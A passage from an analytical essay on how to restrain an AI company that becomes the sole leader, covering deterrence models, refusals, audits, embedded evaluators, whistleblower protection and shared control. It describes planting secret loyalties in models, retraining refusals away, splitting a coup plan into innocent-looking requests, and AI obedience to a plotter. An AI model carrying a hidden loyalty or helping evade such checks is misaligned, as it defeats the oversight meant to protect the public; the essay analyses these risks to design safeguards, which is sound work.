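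Whoever punishes misuse also needs a check, because the ruler in Myerson's model can profit from punishing innocent governors. If he dismisses one, he cancels what he owes her and can sell the job to somebody else. Other officials therefore have to witness the trial, and they must be able to hurt the ruler if he cheats. An overseer that could fine an AI leader heavily would need to be watched by witnesses with similar power over it.

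### Why a large lead lowers both the chance and the cost

The chance of stopping a leader's plot is the chance of discovering it multiplied by the chance of defeating it once discovered. Suppose outsiders have a 90 per cent chance of discovering a plot by one of several competing companies, and an 80 per cent chance of defeating it once discovered. Their overall chance of stopping the plot is 72 per cent, which is just enough to deter a company with a G of 100 and an S of 50.

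Now suppose the company pulls far ahead. Its AI is better at hiding evidence than other people's AI is at finding it, so the chance of discovery falls to 50 per cent. Its AI also plans and fights better, so the chance of stopping a discovered plot falls to 20 per cent. The chance that a plot is both discovered and stopped is then only 10 per cent, so the loss from failure would have to exceed 900 to deter the company.

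The penalty for a failed attempt, S, is likely to fall instead. A government can fine an ordinary company, imprison its executives or close it down, but it could hardly close a company whose AI it relied on for protection against attacks by other AIs. The leader might be able to call a failed attempt an accident, apologise and keep its data centres. If S fell to 5, deterrence would require a 95 per cent chance of stopping the company, while the actual chance would have fallen to 10 per cent.

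A leader that survives its failures can also try again. If others have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. A bank robber usually goes to prison after the first attempt, which prevents a second.

A large lead could make a leader easier to deter from seizing power, because a leader that was already rich, safe and admired would gain less from success and lose more from failure. If its gain from success (G) were only 10 and its loss from failure (S) were 50, a chance of failure of about 17 per cent would deter it. But this holds only if others could take away its wealth and safety, and a large lead makes that less likely.

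### Why a ruler may want limits

Some rulers have accepted limits because the limits made them stronger. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* describes how the English Crown could borrow far more, at lower interest, once limits on its power made lenders confident that the government would repay them. The loans helped it pay for wars with France.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) makes a similar argument about political supporters. A leader trying to win power promises rewards to the people who fight for him. After winning, he may be tempted to keep the rewards for himself. Supporters who foresee this won't join him, so a leader who can break promises freely finds it hard to win.

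Myerson's mathematical model concerns an island whose ruler receives a steady income until a challenger defeats him. In one example, the income is 90 a year, challengers arrive at random about once every five years, and each battle costs every captain 5. A ruler with n captains beats a rival with m captains with probability:

n^1.5 / (n^1.5 + m^1.5)

Equal forces therefore have equal chances. Myerson compares three kinds of ruler by what happens when they cheat a captain.

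| Kind of ruler | What happens if he cheats one captain | Strongest rival against whom he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler | Only that captain leaves, because the others don't find out | About 12 captains |
| Ruler with a weak court | All the captains desert him at the next battle | About 16 captains |
| Ruler with a strong court | The captains depose him at once | About 38 captains |

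When every ruler has a strong court and chooses the best size of force, each has 30 captains. Each captain gets 2.5 a year, for a total of 75 of the island's 90. A ruler with only a weak court who faced such a rival could stop paying his captains and keep the whole 90 until the next challenger arrived. That would be worth 360 to him at the model's discount rate, compared with at most about 109 if he kept his promises. Potential captains can work this out, so nobody joins him. A strong court solves the problem because a ruler who cheats loses everything immediately.

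This fits the evidence that supposedly absolute kings such as Louis XIV had to respect the privileges of their nobles. Stalin is harder to explain, because he terrorised his own supporters. According to Myerson, Stalin kept them too suspicious of one another to act together, and his early supporters failed to foresee what he would do. After his death, the Soviet party elite gained more secure privileges.

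A court with no real power wouldn't be enough to constrain a leader. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other elites access to the state, which turns those elites into possible challengers. Similarly, an AI company's advisory board wouldn't constrain a chief executive who could ignore it, even if it resembled a court.

### Supporters who are machines

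Myerson's ruler accepts limits because he faces rivals and needs supporters who can refuse to fight. A sole AI leader may face no rivals and need no such supporters. If challengers came once a century instead of once every five years, the value of cheating everyone and keeping the island's income until the next battle would rise from 360 to 1,500. If they never came, the ruler wouldn't need captains to defend him.

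AI workers could also remove the need to keep promises. A captain wants to know whether he will get his reward, but an AI system trained to obey would fight without one. The leader could run thousands of copies that never communicated, and so have an absolute ruler's position without his weakness. Stalin could rule his supporters by terror only after they had made a mistake, but a leader with obedient AI systems wouldn't depend on such a mistake.

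Part of Myerson's reason would still apply if the AI systems could refuse orders or distrust the leader, because the leader would then have to treat them somewhat like captains. But a leader that wanted absolute power would try to train such behaviour out of them, which no king could do with his nobles.

A company has much more reason to accept limits before it becomes the sole leader, because it still needs investors, chip suppliers, skilled staff and a tolerant government. All of them might ask what will happen to them after it wins, and they could demand a share of control in return for their help. That control would be useful later only if it included the power to stop the company after it no longer needed them.

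Even a successful court might protect only its own members. Myerson says a ruler can cheat people his courtiers regard as outsiders without losing the courtiers' trust. Ten executives could therefore hold one another to sharing power while helping one another take it from everyone else. They might also want to keep their group small. In Myerson's example, captains settle on a group of 18 instead of 30 because each new member takes an equal share of the island's income.

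A court can protect outsiders if its members treat a broken promise to the public as a warning that promises to them may be broken too. Myerson thinks supporters can make a leader obey a written constitution this way. If the leader has always promised to respect it, they may take a violation as a sign that he will cheat them next. Similarly, if an AI company recruits staff with public promises about how it will use its power, they could take a broken promise as a warning and leave. This would restrain the company for as long as it couldn't replace them with AI.

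## Rules, audits and refusals that bind one leader

A sole leader's AI workers would not resign over a broken promise, but their developer could train them to refuse certain orders. Other checks could make misuse harder while leaving one organisation in control of the technology. Davidson and colleagues propose most of the checks discussed below in their report on coups. Each one's value depends heavily on who can verify that it works and who can remove it.

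| Check | Misuse it blocks | Who has to verify it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that obeys the law and refuses to help with a coup | Open orders to break the law or seize power | Independent teams that try to make the AI misbehave | Anyone able to retrain the AI |
| Security against executives | Tampering with models, and private use of unrestricted ones | Security staff and outside testers | Executives who can dismiss the security staff |
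| Audits for secret loyalties | A coup by AI that secretly serves one person | Auditors who can see the training data and code | The developer, unless a law requires audits |
| Disclosure of capabilities and computing use | Secret projects | Auditors who can check the developer's figures | The developer, unless a law requires disclosure |
| Protection for staff who report abuse | Plots that need human helpers | Courts or regulators | The developer if it is company policy, the legislature if it is law |
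| Licensing and inspection | Building or using a dangerous model without approval | Government inspectors with enough expertise | The legislature, or officials who stop enforcing the rules |

### AI that refuses illegal orders

A model spec describes how an AI system should behave, and developers train their systems to follow it. Davidson and colleagues want model specs to require AI to obey the law and refuse to take part in coups or illegal hacking. If a chief executive told such a system to disable the police's computers, it would refuse him as it would a customer.

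Requiring AI to obey the law isn't enough, because some steps towards a coup may be legal. Planting a secret loyalty in an AI system might break no law, so AI that does research also needs a rule against helping anyone to plant one or to get around the developer's security. A more tentative proposal is that autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising.

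Requests that break these rules can be hard to recognise. Lobbying for a law that favours the company is legal, for example, and both defenders and attackers need to find flaws in a network. A plotter could divide his plan into many requests that each look innocent. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to keep records of requests and look for suspicious patterns, taking each user's job into account.

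These reviews also help when refusals are imperfect. Suppose an AI refuses a forbidden request 99 times out of 100. An executive who can try 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting an answer. If each refusal also had a 2 per cent chance of leading a reviewer to stop him, his chance of getting an answer before being stopped would fall to about a third. Reviews would be much less useful for military AI, because a single obeyed order might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

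The people who train an AI to refuse can also train it to stop refusing. Researchers often fine-tune a finished model, or train it a little more, and this could remove its refusals by accident or on purpose. Refusals therefore protect the public only if someone controls who can change the model.

### Security against the chief executive

Security normally protects a company from thieves and spies, and executives decide who gets access. To prevent misuse by a leader, security would have to restrict the executives too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers avoid making versions of a model that refuse nothing. If developers do make one, people should be able to use it only through a system that records their requests, or with several people's permission.

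A developer could make tampering harder by dividing the work among teams, so that the people who write the model spec don't prepare the training data or train the model. If a plotter needs an accomplice in each of four teams and has a 10 per cent chance of finding one in any team, his chance of finding all four is 0.01 per cent. But dividing the work helps much less against a chief executive who appoints the head of every team, because he could choose accomplices from the start.

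After training, the developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the weights. People who keep copies of the code in several safe places can later check whether anyone has changed the model. However, this check can't detect a loyalty that somebody planted during training.

Davidson and colleagues also want a team to act as plotters and try to obtain an unrestricted model or insert a loyalty into a model. These measures would slow research and create records that courts could demand as evidence. Security that adds little burden is therefore harder to remove, since an executive can't easily argue that it is holding the company back.

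### Audits of models and training data

Davidson and colleagues report that in the 2025 blind test, every team that could see the training data found the model's hidden objective. They want auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data, the code that produced the data and the history of changes to that code.

Companies may refuse to show outsiders so much. Davidson and colleagues suggest that an internal team could then do the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one, or that outsiders could question an AI system that reads confidential records without revealing them. Both compromises are weak against a plot by the chief executive, who employs the internal team and might have tampered with the AI.

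Auditors also need time. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A sole leader's auditors would probably have even more to examine, and the best AI for analyzing it would belong to the leader.

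Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers will criticise a company that gives them access. In May, METR (2026) judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Such criticism can embarrass a company, but a reviewer can't order it to stop.

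### Why secrecy weakens the other checks

An auditor can't examine a model without knowing that it exists, and an employee can't report a project hidden from him. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that such secrecy is likely by default. Its author guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after they first have it. The author expects this delay to grow once AI can automate research, because company leaders will fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down.

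Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for making sure the AI was safe, and a similarly small group would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. If AI research sped up twelvefold, six months of secrecy would hide six years of progress at today's pace.

The essay proposes public reporting duties to prevent this:

- Once its models reach an agreed score on certain tests, a company would publish its best internal results.
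- It would publish a safety case, a detailed argument for why its AI doesn't endanger the public, and keep it up to date.
- Its employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers could use its internal models under close monitoring.

Davidson and colleagues also want developers to disclose who uses their AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. Suppose a company has a million chips but accounts for only 920,000. An auditor could ask what the other 80,000 are used for and check the total against the chip makers' sales records. If publishing some information would be dangerous, Davidson and colleagues want the company to share it with many of its own employees, independent auditors, government officials and legislators from all the major parties.

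The main objection to disclosure is that it would help rivals and criminals. The essay's author used to oppose openness because it might intensify the race to build AGI, but now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway and that China will learn what is happening. The Soviet Union learned about the American atomic bomb project even though the project was kept secret from Congress. This reply works well for powerful states with good spies, but less well for small groups, which a sole leader is supposed to stop. Such groups would learn much less from test results than from model weights, but they would still learn what is possible.

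A commenter on the essay warned that if a company announced that it had extremely powerful AI, the government might take control of it, shifting power from the company's leaders to the president. The author admits that even with full disclosure, the same small group would make the decisions. Others would have more time to object, but they would still need some power of their own to change the outcome.

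### Staff who report abuse

Employees may be the only people who can reveal what a company has left out of its reports. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving staff secure ways to report abuse and protecting them from retaliation. They also suggest training AI systems to alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to protect staff. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators. He says in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that the company told him it was firing him over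 how he communicated with METR, but gave no details. Balesni says the company thought he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its secrets.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising concerns. According to its statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, an investigation found that the three researchers had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because the company keeps the evidence private. A leader that fired someone for exposing a real plot could give the same explanation. Effective protection therefore needs somebody outside the company, such as a judge, who can see the evidence and overrule the company.

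The three researchers warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. If so, it did damage whether or not OpenAI was justified. In the earlier example, a plot that needs fifty employees had a 0.5 per cent chance of staying secret if one employee in ten would expose it. If fear reduced that share to one in fifty, the chance would rise to 36 per cent.

### Evaluators inside the companies

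In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

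The terms differ considerably. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers its work at OpenAI, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of the conditions.

| Terms | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
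|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it considers insecure, technically infeasible or commercially harmful to share |
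| Control over publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluators can say about limits | They can publicly question redactions | They can explain how redactions affect their conclusions |

METR has the best terms of any evaluator at Anthropic. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, for example, needs the company's approval to publish.

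Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that METR's assessment at OpenAI will be narrower than METR proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the promise.

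Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, a condition that matters particularly for detecting a plot. If an employee described an executive's attempt to tamper with a model, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then tell the public only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions. That might prompt an investigation, but only if somebody had the power to conduct one.

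Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it resembles contracting more than auditing.

The assessments at OpenAI are also mostly about AI that disobeys the company. Apollo, for instance, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A model that was secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what he intended. Evaluators with access to training data might still discover the loyalty, but they would be more likely to if they were looking for it.

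These arrangements are voluntary, so each company could end its own. Anthropic has already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, by dropping a pledge to pause. People could see that the pledge had gone. If a company ended an evaluator's access, that would also warn the public, though a sole leader might not care.

### The White House accord and the law

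The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September 2026, also relies on the companies. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Each company agreed to monitor its models, assign an internal team to check the controls, hire an independent evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process. OpenAI says its new assessments support this commitment.

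The accord is not a law. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The board committee is the part most likely to restrain a chief executive, if he can't choose or dismiss its members. But the controls are meant to ensure that systems work as intended, so they may not catch a system that an executive intends to misuse.

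A licensing requirement would be harder for a company to discard. Davidson and colleagues suggest that governments could require approval before certain dangerous AI developments or uses. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for examining advanced models before their public release. Even a compulsory check before release would miss a leader that used its best model only internally. To cover such use, inspectors would have to examine models before the company's own staff began using them.

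Some public authorities have powers that the companies can't remove alone:

- Illinois has passed an audit law, but it applies only from 2028. By then, AI may already be developing its successors without human involvement, so the audits may come too late to check the systems that start that process.
- The European Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and fine their developers. A leader that wanted European customers would have a reason to cooperate, but it might avoid these rules by keeping its strongest model for itself.
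- California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can force a company to reveal documents and pay for harm, but it usually starts after the harm has happened.

All three rely on the developer obeying a court or regulator. That is realistic for the companies of 2026, which still have rivals and need customers, but would be less so for a leader that had replaced most of the people it depended on.

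### Why removable checks can still help

Davidson and colleagues point out that safeguards a determined leader could remove might still stop an opportunist. A leader might not consider a coup until an unrestricted AI told him it was the best way to achieve his goals and offered a plan he could deny. Without access to such an AI, he might never form the intention.

Suppose that among a hundred possible leaders, eight would seize power only if it were easy and two would try however hard it was. A removable check that stopped only those eight would reduce the risk from 10 to 2 per cent. The other two would have to remove the check first, which would warn the board, the staff or the government in time to respond.

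Checks are especially useful early, before the leader has outgrown its rivals. Both secret loyalties and honesty can pass from one generation of AI to the next. If auditors make sure that the first AI systems that do AI research are honest, those systems may refuse to plant a loyalty in their successors or help an executive dismantle the company's security.

A sole leader that accepts checks on its power has plenty of time to change its mind. If there were a 5 per cent chance each year that it would remove them, the chance that it had done so within twenty years would be about 64 per cent. Checks that give power to others who would resist losing it, such as a legislature that can block a senior appointment, would be harder to remove than rules the leader merely imposes on itself.

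### When the government is the leader or its partner

Government inspection gives little protection against a plot that includes the head of government. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that a company's leaders would want to involve the president even if they planned to take power for themselves. If he learned of the project only when an employee exposed it, he might shut it down. But if the leaders had already persuaded him that the project needed protection from China, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The White House could then help discredit the employee's report, and other parts of the government might be unable to stop the project without the president's approval.

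The people who verify a state project therefore can't all answer to the head of state. Davidson and colleagues recommend oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries. They suggest that the legislature approve the most senior appointments and that several people approve the most dangerous decisions. Courts and opposition parties could also keep copies of each model's digital fingerprint, so the project couldn't secretly change a model after they approved it.

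An AI that obeys the law would refuse a president's illegal order, but a president whose party controlled the legislature might be able to change the law. Davidson and colleagues therefore want a further rule that government AI must not serve partisan interests. The rule would let officials use AI to search all tax returns for fraud, but not to search only those of the opposition's donors. To check compliance, opposition legislators would need to see records of how officials used the AI, even in classified projects.

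Davidson and colleagues prefer a partnership with private companies to full nationalisation. In a partnership, the government can't change the contract on its own, and the contract could let either side veto especially dangerous projects. The government's attempt to cut Anthropic off from federal business shows the limits of this protection. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government would have had a stronger reason to take the company over.

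Allied countries would be harder for a president to control than his own officials. He couldn't dismiss their inspectors, but he could expel them. To restrain him after that, the allies would need something he still wanted from them, such as the machines and materials for making more chips.

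## Sharing access or control with others

A threat to withhold chip-making machines works only while the leader needs more chips. After that, other people could restrain the leader only if they had powerful AI of their own or real authority over the leader's AI.

### Why a counterweight is also a danger

Stopping an AI leader may take AI nearly as good as its own, and whoever holds such AI could misuse it too. How much danger a second holder adds depends on the kind of misuse. A strong second holder could stop a leader from seizing power, because the leader would have to defeat everyone who resists. But it could do little except threaten revenge if the leader wanted to release a plague, because the leader would have to succeed only once.

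Suppose a sole leader has a 2 per cent chance each year of seizing power and a 0.1 per cent chance of causing mass death, for a total of about 2.1 per cent. If a second holder has the same inclinations and each would defeat the other's attempt to seize power four times out of five, the chance of a successful seizure falls to about 0.8 per cent, the chance of mass death rises to 0.2 per cent, and the total is about 1 per cent. With fifty holders, the chance of mass death alone would be 4.9 per cent, even if nobody could seize power. In this example, people are safer with two holders than with a sole leader, but in more danger with fifty.

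Davidson and colleagues describe the same trade-off between coups and the spread of dangerous capabilities. They strongly recommend against letting only one actor use such a capability. They would share each kind of ability differently:

- **Military research:** few people should have it, but several government bodies should oversee its use.
- **Hacking:** people who secure critical systems should get it first, under close monitoring, and others later.
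- **AI research:** the developer's employees and auditors should have it, so that nobody can plant a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.
- **Strategy:** nearly everyone should have it. If that would be too disruptive, it should at least go to staff, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments.

These differences make sense, because strategic advice gives a plotter much less of an advantage if his opponents have it too, while instructions for making a plague work no matter who else has them. But one general model may have all four abilities. A developer can share the model's strategic advice and withhold its help with hacking only while the safeguards work, and anyone with the weights may be able to train the safeguards away.

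### Use, weights and the right to decide

A leader can give others access to its model, which it can revoke at any time, or the model's weights, which it can't take back. It can also give others a vote or a veto over what it does with its AI. This adds a check on the leader without adding anyone who could misuse the AI alone, but only if the leader can't ignore their vote or veto.

Davidson and colleagues mention the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as one precedent. The United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent, and Britain gave its consent before the bombing of Japan. But Britain had no means of enforcing its veto, and it responded by building its own bomb, partly because Congress had cut off most atomic cooperation in 1946. The two governments dropped the veto in 1948.

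The main proposals differ in what they share and in how easily the leader could take it back.

| Proposal | What others get | Leader misuse it hinders | Proliferation it allows | Can the leader revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap access to nearly the best models | Use | Hoarding AI so that nobody can resist | Little, if the leader screens users | Yes, at once |
| Sale of somewhat weaker models | Weights | Building an overwhelming lead | A lot, since buyers can misuse or lose the weights | Only for future models |
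| Central project limited to the first stage of training | Use, and possibly weights, for companies that adapt the models | Monopoly prices, lobbying and control over how people use AI | Some, especially if companies get weights | Yes, unless the government stops it |
| Sale of every model the leader uses internally | Use | Secretly using better AI than anyone else has | A lot, unless safeguards work | Not lawfully, but it could hide a model |
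| One company with shareholders worldwide | Votes and profits | Control by one government or a few owners | Little | The company or its host government might ignore shareholders |
| Time-limited coalition of democracies | Votes, keys and off-switches | Seizure of the AI by one member | Little, apart from a greater risk of spying | Only by getting around the keys and switches |

### Selling nearly the best models

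In a Forethought comparison of having one Western AI project or several, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading project to sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. This would keep it from hoarding its abilities or charging monopoly prices. For example, an opposition party could use the models to plan a campaign, and a hospital could use them to find flaws in its software.

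However, every request would go through the leader's computers. The leader could read the opposition's plans, secretly give it worse advice, or cut it off on the day of a coup. Cheap access would therefore help people become richer and better informed, but it would do little to protect them from the leader.

Hadshar and Davidson also suggest requiring the leader to sell other AI projects the weights of models that took up to a tenth of the effective computing of its best model. Effective computing is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for how efficient the methods are, so doubling the efficiency counts the same as doubling the calculation. If the leader's best model took 10²⁸ units, it would have to sell the weights of models that took up to 10²⁷.

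This rule limits the leader's advantage even if progress speeds up. If effective computing grows tenfold a year, buyers are about a year behind. If faster AI research makes effective computing grow tenfold a month, they are about a month behind. At that pace, a rule that let the leader wait a year before selling its weights would leave buyers twelve tenfold steps behind.

But the same rule steadily spreads the capabilities the leader was supposed to keep scarce. If effective computing grows tenfold a year and the leader's AI can design a plague in 2031, buyers will have a similar model in about 2032. If thieves have a 5 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of four buyers, the chance of at least one theft is 18.5 per cent a year. The leader could refuse to sell newer models but couldn't recall those it had already sold.

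Hadshar and Davidson think these sales, cheap access and outside oversight could make it very unlikely that the leading project would become able to dominate everyone else, though it would still be hugely powerful. But if the measures worked that well, others could resist the project, so it would no longer be a sole leader as defined here. The measures are therefore better understood as a way to avoid having a sole leader than as a way to make one safe.

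### A project that only starts the training

Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text and other data. This is the longest and usually the most expensive stage of training. They then fine-tune the model to follow instructions or do particular jobs. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project limited to pre-training models and testing their safety. Private companies would fine-tune the models and compete to sell access to them.

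The project couldn't charge monopoly prices to the public or choose which customers got good service. Hadshar and Davidson also suggest restricting its right to make money, buy advertisements, invest in media companies or lobby politicians. No other Western project could pre-train models at that level, so Western projects wouldn't race each other to do so carelessly.

The main weakness is that every company would sell a descendant of the same model. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training might reach every company's customers, because later training doesn't reliably remove hidden behaviour. The companies would at least be well placed to look for it, since they would study the model closely and would suffer if customers found it first.

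The limit on the project's activities would also be hard to check. Fine-tuning takes much less computing than pre-training, so the project could secretly fine-tune a model for its own use. Some versions of the idea let the project train AI agents to do its research. The head of the project would then legally have the obedient AI workforce that a plotter needs.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that such limits are policies, so a project could abandon them more easily than a company could ignore its competitors. They hadn't seen any plan they thought would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its limits.

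### Selling whatever the company uses

Rules about products on the market don't cover models that a company keeps for itself. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced future systems to run first inside the companies that develop them. In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes requiring companies to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally, with a third party checking that they do. A chief executive could then use only AI that his rivals, the police and journalists could also use.

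The rule would need at least three further details to work:

- **A limit on price.** A company could technically obey by charging a million dollars per question.
- **A limit on the company's share of computing.** If it had a million chips and sold the use of only 100,000, it could run nine times as many copies as all its customers together.
- **An exception for testing.** A company has to run a model to find out whether it is safe to sell. Without a time limit, a plotter could call anything a test.

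Safeguards raise a harder question, because a company may have both a public version of a model and one with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does. If a rule like Cotra's covered only the public version, executives could keep a stronger one for themselves. If it covered both, anybody could buy help with a cyberattack. A company could avoid the problem by not using the stronger version at all, but then it couldn't repair software with that version.

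This conflicts directly with the case for a sole leader. The leader would need excellent hacking AI to find and sabotage hidden projects, but under Cotra's rule those projects could buy the same AI to defend themselves. Cotra, however, wants to keep private companies from having the power of states, not to preserve a sole leader. Her rule would serve her aim well if the public version were safe.

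### Three votes out of five

Sharing the right to decide might avoid this conflict. Suppose five parties jointly control a model, and three of them must agree to any dangerous use. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being willing to misuse it. There are ten ways to choose three parties out of five, so the chance that exactly three are willing is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.81 per cent

Adding the small chances that four or all five are willing gives a total of about 0.9 per cent. A sole leader with the same inclination would have a 10 per cent chance of misusing the AI. If each of the five had its own copy and could act alone, the chance that at least one would misuse it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, which is nearly fifty times the chance when they share one copy and vote on its use.

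Requiring more votes makes misuse rarer but makes necessary actions easier to block. Suppose each party also has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to let the AI stop an attack.

| Votes needed | Chance of misuse | Chance of wrongly blocking a defence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

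Davidson and colleagues suggest something similar for robot armies. Several people would have to approve an order to a large group of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes in their objectives, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Alternatively, each officer could command only a small group of weapons, so that a general who wanted to use them all would need many officers to agree.

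The figure of 0.9 per cent depends on the parties deciding independently. If one president appoints three of the five and they obey him, misuse requires only that he be willing, so the chance is back to 10 per cent, as if he had no partners. If he controls two of the five, he needs one more vote, and the chance is about 2.8 per cent.

Collusion can do even more damage. If any willing party could bribe or threaten two others into agreeing, one willing party would be enough, and the chance would return to 41 per cent. Parties may also vote alike without meaning to, for example if all five ask the leader's own AI for advice.

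### A company that anyone can own part of

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, a much less drastic arrangement than the surveillance he discussed in 2019. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several, and says he isn't putting the model forward with very high conviction.

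In the single-company version, an American corporation called AGI Corp sells shares widely, including to rivals of the United States, perhaps with a 20 per cent limit for any one country. Friendly governments help it get far ahead by subsidising it and making rules that limit its competitors' access to chips. It can also buy its competitors, and the American government agrees not to enforce antitrust law against it. The government can still forbid unsafe products or halt development, but promises not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell their shares.

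Bostrom argues that sharing control through company shares might be more reliable than creating a new institution, because people already understand and respect property rights. Rich and powerful shareholders would have a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. Power would also be divided, since the company would run the AI and the government could stop it.

He compares the company with an American state project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same share and close to 1 if one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Both are very unequal, but the company is slightly less so.

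However, owning shares can bring little control. Bostrom suggests three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class, while the third would go to founders and other key parties. If there were a billion shares of the first class, 100 million of the second and 10 million of the third, the third class would make up less than 1 per cent of the shares but have 83 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

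Even shareholders with many votes need to know what the executives are doing. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. The comparison table in *Open global investment comparisons and critique* rates the single-company version "low" for concentration of power. That rating seems too low for a company whose rivals the government has helped to remove, because spreading the profits does little to stop the few people who operate the AI from misusing it.

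Critics also say that the model doesn't deal with misuse, and that investors can't be sure even the American government would keep its promises. Bostrom replies that other rules could be added to deal with misuse, and that foreigners still buy American bonds, so they evidently expect the government to pay its debts. But the government would be much more tempted to break its promises to investors in a company that could dominate the world than to default on its bonds.

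For this reason, Bostrom also suggests a technical protection. Each of several countries would use a secret digital key to send regular signed messages to the company's American data centres, which would stop if too few messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold their messages to halt the data centres. Bostrom intends this to protect investors from the American government. The same keys could restrain the company's executives if the countries agreed on what counted as misuse and the executives couldn't remove the shutdown mechanism.

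### A coalition of democracies

Bostrom's company would operate under the laws of one country. Forethought prefers a project run by several democratic governments, because very fast progress in AI could turn the first AGI project into something like a world government. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be good, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project.

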